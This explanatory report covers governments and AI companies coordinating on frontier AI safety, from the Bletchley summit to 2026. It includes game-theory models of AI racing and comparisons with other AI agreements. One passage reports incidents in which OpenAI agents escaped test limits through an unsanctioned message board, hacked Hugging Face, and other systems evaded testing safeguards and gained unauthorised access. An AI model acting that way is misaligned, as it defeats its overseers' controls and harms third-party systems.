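# International coordination on frontier AI safety between governments and companies

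## What coordination on frontier AI safety is and how it began

International coordination on frontier AI safety is the joint effort by governments and AI companies to manage the severe risks of the most capable AI models. Those risks include models helping people build weapons or break into computer systems, and humans losing control of the models. The effort took its present shape in November 2023, when the British government brought ministers, company heads and researchers to Bletchley Park in England. It has since produced declarations, company promises, government testing bodies and shared scientific reports, but very little of this is legally binding. In 2026, after incidents in which AI systems got past limits set by their developers, a growing number of governments and some companies began to ask for legally binding rules.

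### Basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments at Bletchley agreed on a similar definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in November 2023 but has long since ceased to be one.

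A definition that moves like this stays current, but someone has to decide whether each model falls under it. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) also define the frontier by capability and decline to set a threshold for model size or training computation. They include agents, which are systems that use a model to plan and carry out tasks with little human help. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such a threshold is easier to apply than a judgement about capability, but it becomes a less accurate guide to capability as developers learn to get more out of the same computation.

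A *developer* is a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A hospital that runs a chatbot built on a developer's model is only a deployer. Governments and companies distinguished between these roles at Bletchley in a second text, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). Under it, developers test their models and fix the weaknesses they find, while deployers and users are responsible for safe use.

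A *coordination framework* is a standing arrangement through which several governments, or governments and developers, align their responses to a shared risk. One example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), through which government testing bodies from several countries work on common methods. A single summit is not a coordination framework, although its participants may use it to set one up.

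A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. In October 2026, the White House and several leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. A company that withdrew from it could not be fined for doing so, but might lose goodwill or prompt a legislature to act.

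A *binding rule* is an obligation in domestic law or a treaty that a state or company can be held to. The AI Act is the main example here, since it places legal duties on the developers of the most capable models sold in the EU. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, contrast it with the approach of the UK, which up to that time had set up a testing institute and hosted a summit but had not regulated the development of frontier models.

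### Why there are two kinds of party

A few companies have the frontier models, the staff who understand them and the computing power to train and run them. A government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do must persuade its developer to give access or pass a law requiring it. French President Emmanuel Macron complained about this at the United Nations in September 2026 and called for the capacity to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors" (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

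Few governments have that capacity. Qiao and colleagues assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI risks and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. (They worked from public information up to August 2026, so any secret testing programme would have escaped them.)

Only governments have the legal authority to forbid a release or to require a test of every developer, competitors included. They also hold secret information about threats. For example, a developer checking whether its model would help someone attack a power grid can switch off the safeguards and ask the model anything, but may not know which steps real attackers fail at. An intelligence agency may know, but cannot publish the answer. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) similarly gives the value of government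 expertise and sensitive data as one reason for official testing of the most advanced models.

A plainer reason for bringing in governments is that developers have a commercial interest in passing their own tests. "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said at the end of the Bletchley summit, as quoted in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

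### The Bletchley Park summit

The AI Safety Summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, industry, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

On the first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The countries included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration mostly described the risks. The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. They worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the spread of disinformation. They assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and agreed to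 build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write national policies in response, which could differ from country to country.

The declaration contains no deadline, threshold or penalty. Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit* (2023) quotes Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, as conceding that the summit "isn't designed to produce a blueprint for global legislation". The declaration's importance was diplomatic, and Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

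On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China reached an agreement that went further. Ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) and the EU met the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants endorsed a plan to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. Developers would keep running their own tests. Governments would ensure outside evaluations of models developed in their countries, build the public capacity for those evaluations, and share results, where they safely could, with other countries where the models would be used.

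British ministers described this plan in stronger terms than its text supports. *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology department's report to the UK Parliament, described a "joint agreement" that frontier models would undergo safety tests before and after release. A UK government press release announced a move away from relying on companies alone to judge safety. In the text, governments "recognise their increasing role" in outside evaluation and plan to invest "depending on their circumstances". Axios called the agreement non-binding. No company took on a legal duty to hand over a model, and nobody settled what would happen if a model did badly on a test.

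The summit did leave working institutions behind. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The countries present also backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. In the week before the summit, seven developers had published their safety policies with the British government's encouragement.

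Some participants wanted to go much further. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others proposed that models above certain capability thresholds should be presumed dangerous until their developers showed otherwise, or that governments should test models early in training, not only around release. The chair recorded these ideas and left them to later summits.

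### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept safety near the centre of the agenda but added other goals. The participants in the leaders' session were the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government, they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that developers promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish policies on dangerous capabilities, and that governments agreed to link their safety institutes in a network.

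The AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 was a larger and different kind of meeting, with participants from more than 100 countries. Its statement opens with the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, besides the EU and the African Union. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that China signed, and lists the future of work, sustainable growth and the environment among the priorities.

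India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit with France, hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers arranged it around the themes of people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

The summits' emphasis shifted, as their titles show, from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". Economic benefit was on the programme from the start, since the last of Bletchley's five objectives was to showcase the good that safe AI could do, but by Paris it had moved to the front of the agenda. A likely reason is the longer guest list. Most of the countries that came to Paris train no frontier models, and their governments have more to gain from access to the technology than from test procedures for a few foreign companies. The economic aim has also survived the later change of mood. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in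 North Carolina in September, is about productivity, industry and small businesses.

### Why safety returned in 2026

One cause of this coordination was a run of incidents. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, described the episode in a letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a group of national leaders cited similar events as a reason to act, including systems that had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to other systems. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government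 publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), by the next day 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call for mandatory testing and a possible international body.

The other cause was that developers had begun to use AI to build their next models. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter by the AI Security Institute (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute saw evidence that this practice was speeding up development, but considered it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. Burnham uses less guarded language in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), warning of "a dangerous tipping point" and proposing a Manchester Compact on AI safety for Britain's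 G20 presidency in 2027.

People inside the companies had been making the same case for months. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned leaders that their systems were too dangerous for the companies to govern alone, according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools that could slow development if necessary.

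But the return has been uneven. Every UN member state had a place at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July, but the two leading AI powers were far apart, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests. At the General Assembly in September, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight, while President Donald Trump said that his country would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Xinhua reported. A few weeks later Trump's administration released the Joint Commitment with American companies, so the White House evidently objects less to safety promises than to international control. This is a serious obstacle for the British plan, which needs the support of both Washington and Beijing, as Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should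 push for safer AI*.

Companies kept making new promises in the meantime. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Of the main instruments and proposals as of December 2026, only the AI Act legally binds developers.

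| Instrument | Who is party | What it asks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 29 countries and the EU | Shared understanding of risks; national policies to match | No |
| Bletchley testing plan (2023) | 10 countries, the EU and leading AI companies | Outside tests of new models before and after release | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Developers | Published policies on dangerous capabilities | No |
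| The Network (agreed 2024) | Government testing bodies | Common methods and joint tests | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | EU members; developers that sell in the EU | Assessment and reduction of severe risks; reports of serious incidents | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing; shared incident reports; a possible international body | No, though it seeks mandatory testing |
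| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (October 2026) | White House and leading AI companies | Steps towards a self-regulation standard | No |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Ten principles for human-centred development | No |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | G20 members, if they agree | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks, protection against misuse | Undecided |

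## Why governments and companies might coordinate, and the case against

The usual argument for coordination starts from shared risk. No developer or government has enough reason to be careful on its own, but each would gain if all were careful together. The argument has four premises:

1. Severe harms from frontier AI cross borders.
2. Each developer or state bears the cost of its own caution, while others share the benefit.
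3. Each would be more cautious if it expected the same of the others.
4. An agreement can create that expectation.

### How well the premises hold

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) says that the risks of AI "inherently transcend national boundaries" and that no nation can remain unaffected. One of its own figures suggests that this is too broad. The EU's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 attacks between July 2023 and June 2024, and only 322 of them, about 3 per cent, affected more than one member state. That count covers cyberattacks in general, and the harms that worry governments most would spread further. An engineered pathogen would cross borders, as would a model that copied itself to servers abroad. But a national regulator can deal with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The cross-border argument therefore supports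 coordination on a short list of severe risks, not on AI as a whole.

The claim about costs has more support. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) describes preparation for AI failures as a public good: many people benefit, while the cost falls on whoever slows development or pays for standby capacity. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to states, defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses while its rival continues then becomes less secure by definition. (The formula has no term for accidents, so a lone pause could never pay, however dangerous the technology.)

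Markets give developers some incentive to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes businesses that build on a developer's AI model and lose money when it fails. In its analysis, these businesses will pay more for a safer model, so the developer recovers part of its safety spending, and competition among the businesses generally raises that spending further. This incentive applies to harms that customers bear themselves. A bank will pay extra for a model that leaks less data, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen.

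The heads of the largest AI companies have suggested that each party would be more careful if it expected the others to be. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, quickly agreed. The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. That speed is consistent with each lab having waited for the others, but also with an endorsement that required nothing of them. Putting the agreement into practice is harder, according to the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

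*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played an imaginary AI race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also gave a larger immediate reward but increased the player's risk of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that players would be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round, and those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

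This fits the premise, but the researchers found the pattern only after their planned tests failed. In their game, a setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas a frontier AI disaster could harm everyone.

Whether an agreement can make each side expect restraint depends largely on what a party gains by breaking it. A small game shows how.

### A two-party game

Suppose two parties, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing. They may be companies or states. Restraint means going slowly enough to test a model and fix the problems the tests find. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

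| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. A's expected payoff is 8*p* from restraint and 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*, from racing. Restraint is therefore better for A when *p* is above 2/3. If A puts the chance at 60 per cent, it expects 4.8 from restraint and 5.2 from racing, so it races. B may reason the same way, in which case both race and get 4, although both wanted the 8 that mutual restraint would have given them.

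Two outcomes are stable, mutual restraint and a mutual race, meaning that neither party can do better by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. An agreement in such a game only has to make each side more than two-thirds confident that the other will show restraint; it does not have to make restraint attractive.

Suppose the lone racer gets 9 instead of 6, perhaps because the winner of the race would dominate its rival. Racing then gives A 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 5*p*, and restraint would be better only if *p* exceeded 4/3, which is impossible for a probability. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone cannot solve it, because each side would break the promise even if it were sure that the other would keep it.

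A penalty can make restraint the better choice. Suppose a party that races loses *L* if caught, and is caught with probability *d*. If its partner shows restraint, racing gives it 9 − *dL* on average and restraint gives it 8, so restraint is better when *dL* exceeds 1. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty must exceed 4. If they catch one in twenty, it must exceed 20, more than twice the largest payoff in the game.

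Once *dL* passes 1, mutual restraint is stable but not guaranteed. If the other party races, restraint gives 0 and racing gives 4 − *dL*, so mutual racing is also stable until *dL* reaches 4. Between 1 and 4, the parties are back in a trust dilemma. Each needs to believe that the other will restrain with a probability above (4 − *dL*)/3, which is again two thirds when *dL* is 2. A treaty with moderate penalties would therefore still need trust.

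The dispute over coordination is largely about whether a side would gain more from racing alone than from mutual restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side does best if both hold back, because a race to superintelligence would endanger the winner too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same view with a table in which mutual restraint is worth 5 to each side and racing alone is worth 3. It initially valued mutual restraint at 3, then raised the value to 5 on the ground that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. Someone who doubts that adjustment has no reason to accept the conclusion.

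*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a loss of control costly enough, both prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to stop. If they fear the rival's victory more than a loss of control, racing is the only stable outcome. A race is most likely when the two states are almost level. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain, and so does moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues think there is currently limited room for a moratorium, but that it is growing as concern about loss of control rises.

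Companies might slow down even without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of their top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but pacing, meaning advancing no faster than safety allows, still is. At intermediate risk, both are stable. This middle range has width (1 − *g*)β, where β measures how much a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits. An agreement could therefore matter most when a rival's progress greatly reduces a firm's profits and safety research is slow.

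In one middle-range example, a leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing ends up only 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start, but that is enough to make it race. Secrecy makes matters worse because the longer a firm can hide its internal models, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts.

The two-party game leaves out a lot. Its players choose only once, while real ones meet again and can respond to a breach later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) lists factors that could make an agreement easier, including repeated renewal and better verification, and factors that could make it harder, including false findings, private monitoring and investment decisions. The game also treats a country as one player, although a government and its companies may want different things. Roussel and colleagues defend limiting the game to two players on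 the grounds that few places have the necessary computing power and talent.

Penalties also cannot always be made large enough to deter. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic commitment would change a state's choice if the state thought its survival was at stake. Companies are easier to deter because a government can fine them or bar them from a market.

### What climate experiments found

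Both versions of the game also assume that the players know how much harm racing would do. But nobody knows how capable a frontier model would have to be to become catastrophically dangerous, and experiments designed with climate change in mind suggest that not knowing where such a threshold lies can make cooperation fail.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran the original experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten and did not mention the climate. Each student could contribute to a common pool by buying up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a much larger sum. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged individual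 contributions, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

| What was uncertain | Threshold (chips) | Loss per student | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Size of the loss | 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Location of the threshold | 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

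Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay halved contributions because it made each chip worth less to its buyer. When a group is one chip short of a known threshold, buying that chip for €1 saves the buyer €15. When the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 including the ordinary return. The ten people in the group gain €2 in total, but the buyer is worse off after paying €1 for the chip.

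The students kept their pledges when doing so was in their interest, which is evidence about whether an agreement can create trust. With a known threshold, 98 per cent gave at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged, although the groups had proposed higher targets.

The same reasoning predicts that, with these payoffs, cooperation will fail once the range of possible thresholds is wider than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups in ten made themselves completely safe and the rest had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group escaped the loss.

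Later experiments show that uncertainty about a threshold does not always make cooperation collapse. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played over ten rounds and could see one another's contributions. With a known threshold, 90 per cent of the groups contributed enough to reach it. With a very uncertain one, 30 per cent reached its expected value. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell) reports a larger experiment with 750 people, in which uncertainty hardly reduced contributions when the target was cheap to reach. When the target was expensive, 28 per cent of groups reached it under uncertainty and only 64 per cent did when they knew exactly where it was, so high costs can prevent cooperation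 even without uncertainty.

Mengesha applies this research to frontier AI. Developers and governments disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how others would respond to a warning, so each expects little from the rest and invests too little itself. Mengesha proposes a registry through which they would disclose their plans to one another in advance. The comparison is useful but needs correcting. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location of the threshold or the consequences of crossing it are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg found no such effect for consequences. If the same holds for AI, governments could cooperate without first agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be.

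The other correction concerns the cause of the collapse, which Mengesha attributes to doubt about what others will do. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a student has reason to hold back even when sure that everyone else will pay. Disclosure would not remove that reason, but it could still help somewhat, since *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that early signals of willingness to contribute helped groups. Results in that experiment were worst when players did not even know the probabilities, which is roughly the situation with AI.

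Coordination may also be harder for AI than in the chip game, where a generous student could make up for a stingy one. If a single developer's model could cause a catastrophe, the caution of all the others would not make up for it. However, governments can set a threshold themselves, such as a capability that triggers mandatory tests, and attach a penalty to crossing it. They might put it in the wrong place, but all parties would know where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something similar for the climate, citing the trade restrictions that enforced the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

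### Objections

One could accept all this and still think that two national laws would do more than any international agreement. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Washington and Beijing could order them to test their models and enforce the order with courts and fines, while participants in a summit can only ask. But the two legislatures would face the same game as two companies. A law that slows one country's developers looks to lawmakers like lone restraint, worth 0 in the table, unless they expect the other country to act as well. Something has to create that expectation, even if it is only an understanding between the two governments. The objection does show that an agreement could be limited to two countries. Mengesha, who considers global coordination unrealistic for now, expects arrangements to begin within one country or between two and to spread from there.

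Others fear that coordination would give away a lead. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. An agreement could address this fear by making each side's restraint depend on the other's. How well this works depends on how reliably breaches can be detected, because if one side can cheat in secret, the other has in effect stopped alone.

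The leader gives something up even if everyone complies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that paces itself lets the follower catch up, and if safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing instead. In return for pacing itself, the leader gets a lower risk of a disaster that would also destroy the value of its lead. A well-designed agreement would also limit the damage from cheating. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the most stable agreement is the one under which breaking it first adds least to a party's chance of winning the race.

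Coordination could also harm competition. When leading firms agree to slow down, they are doing what cartels do, and tests that cost a large company little may keep a small one out of the market. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Their model cannot show whether these critics are right, because it has only two firms, allows no new entrants and leaves out customers' welfare.

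Careful design can reduce this danger. An agreement can cover tests and safeguards while leaving prices and customers alone, and governments rather than companies can write the rules. The agreement can also apply only above a certain level of capability, which would exempt most small companies. But the exemption would not protect a new company about to catch up with the leaders, because it would reach the threshold just as it began to threaten them. Public money for its tests would help it more.

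Finally, weak commitments may delay legislation. A company that has signed one can tell legislators that it is already dealing with the problem, and a government that has hosted a summit can claim to have acted. Mengesha answers the related complaint that unenforced mechanisms guarantee nothing by arguing that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need practice. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) gives another reason to start early. Rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when governments would have to work with whatever institutions already existed.

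Neither answer quite meets the objection, which compares weak promises with the law that might have been passed instead, rather than with doing nothing. The record so far is mixed. The EU adopted its AI Act in the same year that companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so promises do not always prevent legislation. Britain relied on promises until at least 2025, but it might not have legislated without them either. A government that wants promises to lead to law could set a date when they expire or become binding, which would make it harder for companies to use them as a reason to delay legislation.

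## How these frameworks differ from other international AI agreements

Governments have agreed on many international texts about AI, but most deal with privacy, children's safety, copyright, jobs or weapons and have little to do with the severe risks of frontier models. A treaty against biased hiring software may do a lot of good, but it isn't progress against engineered pathogens. Four tests distinguish frontier safety frameworks from these other texts.

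### The four tests

1. Object: the framework covers the most capable models, not all AI.
2. Hazard: its purpose is to prevent severe harm, including loss of human control over a model.
3. Addressees: it gives tasks to developers as well as to states.
4. Instrument: it works through testing, thresholds or disclosure.

The testing plan from the Bletchley summit meets all four criteria. The Bletchley Declaration fails only the one on instruments, because it sets up no tests, thresholds or disclosures. Ministers came closer to an instrument in Seoul. In a statement quoted by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, they accepted a role in "identifying thresholds" at which the risks of frontier models would be severe without safeguards.

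Legal force is not one of the tests. A voluntary plan can pass all four, and a binding treaty can fail most of them.

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's reports

The agreement most similar to the summit commitments is the code of conduct that the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued in 2023 through its Hiroshima AI Process. It lists 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. These developers should test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and self-replication, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. They should also label AI-made content, protect personal data and copyright, and direct research towards problems such as climate change.

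In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor who was following the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the resulting system, which opened in February 2025. Organisations answer questions based on the code's 11 actions, about topics such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full, under that organisation's name, without reviewing or verifying them first. It does not certify that those who file comply with the code.

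By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. About 45 organisations filed them, many in both years. They include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. No Chinese company has filed.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework in May to bring in more organisations, especially small and medium-sized businesses. The new version distinguishes between developers of models, developers of applications and deployers. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including the French developer Mistral AI, which had still not appeared on the list six months later.

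The code therefore passes the object test, but the reporting framework no longer does. Both cover severe hazards alongside everyday ones, and both give tasks to companies, with governments as sponsors. Following the code and filing a report are voluntary. Disclosure is a real instrument, but a weak one when nobody checks the answers. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 submissions for the OECD and could compare how organisations described their handling of risk, but such a questionnaire cannot show how well that handling worked.

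### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a treaty on AI. It describes the treaty as the first legally binding international one aimed at making the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed.

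Signing the treaty does not yet bind a country to its obligations. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. The EU made that ratification in May, but it doesn't count toward the three because the EU is not a member state. A waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth ratification, so if the other four all came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

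Once in force, the convention will require each party to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law and, where appropriate, to require testing before the systems are first used. How it applies to companies depends on the party. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

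A party could do all of this without examining a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The convention covers AI in general, deals mostly with abuses of rights, and places its obligations on states. Although it will be binding, it matters less for frontier safety than several non-binding texts.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

One part of the AI Act is much closer to these frameworks. Every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of models with systemic risk must also tell the European Commission when they know that they are developing such a model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The risks listed in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* include loss of control, cyberattacks, risks to fundamental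 rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can request information, seek access to a model for evaluation, issue fines, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

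The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. But on 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that turns the Act's duties into practical steps. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Alibaba are not on the list.

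Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act either way. A developer that doesn't sign must prove compliance in some other way, and the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that ignores the Hiroshima code has no such obligation to prove compliance.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, along with a scientific panel that reports to it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

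The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion, and has so far produced a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs found four areas of emerging convergence: AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills need investment; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four is specifically about the most capable models or severe harm, although safe AI was one of the themes in Geneva.

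Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than what all of them already accept, so its conclusions tend to be general. The next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task because its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The results will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027.

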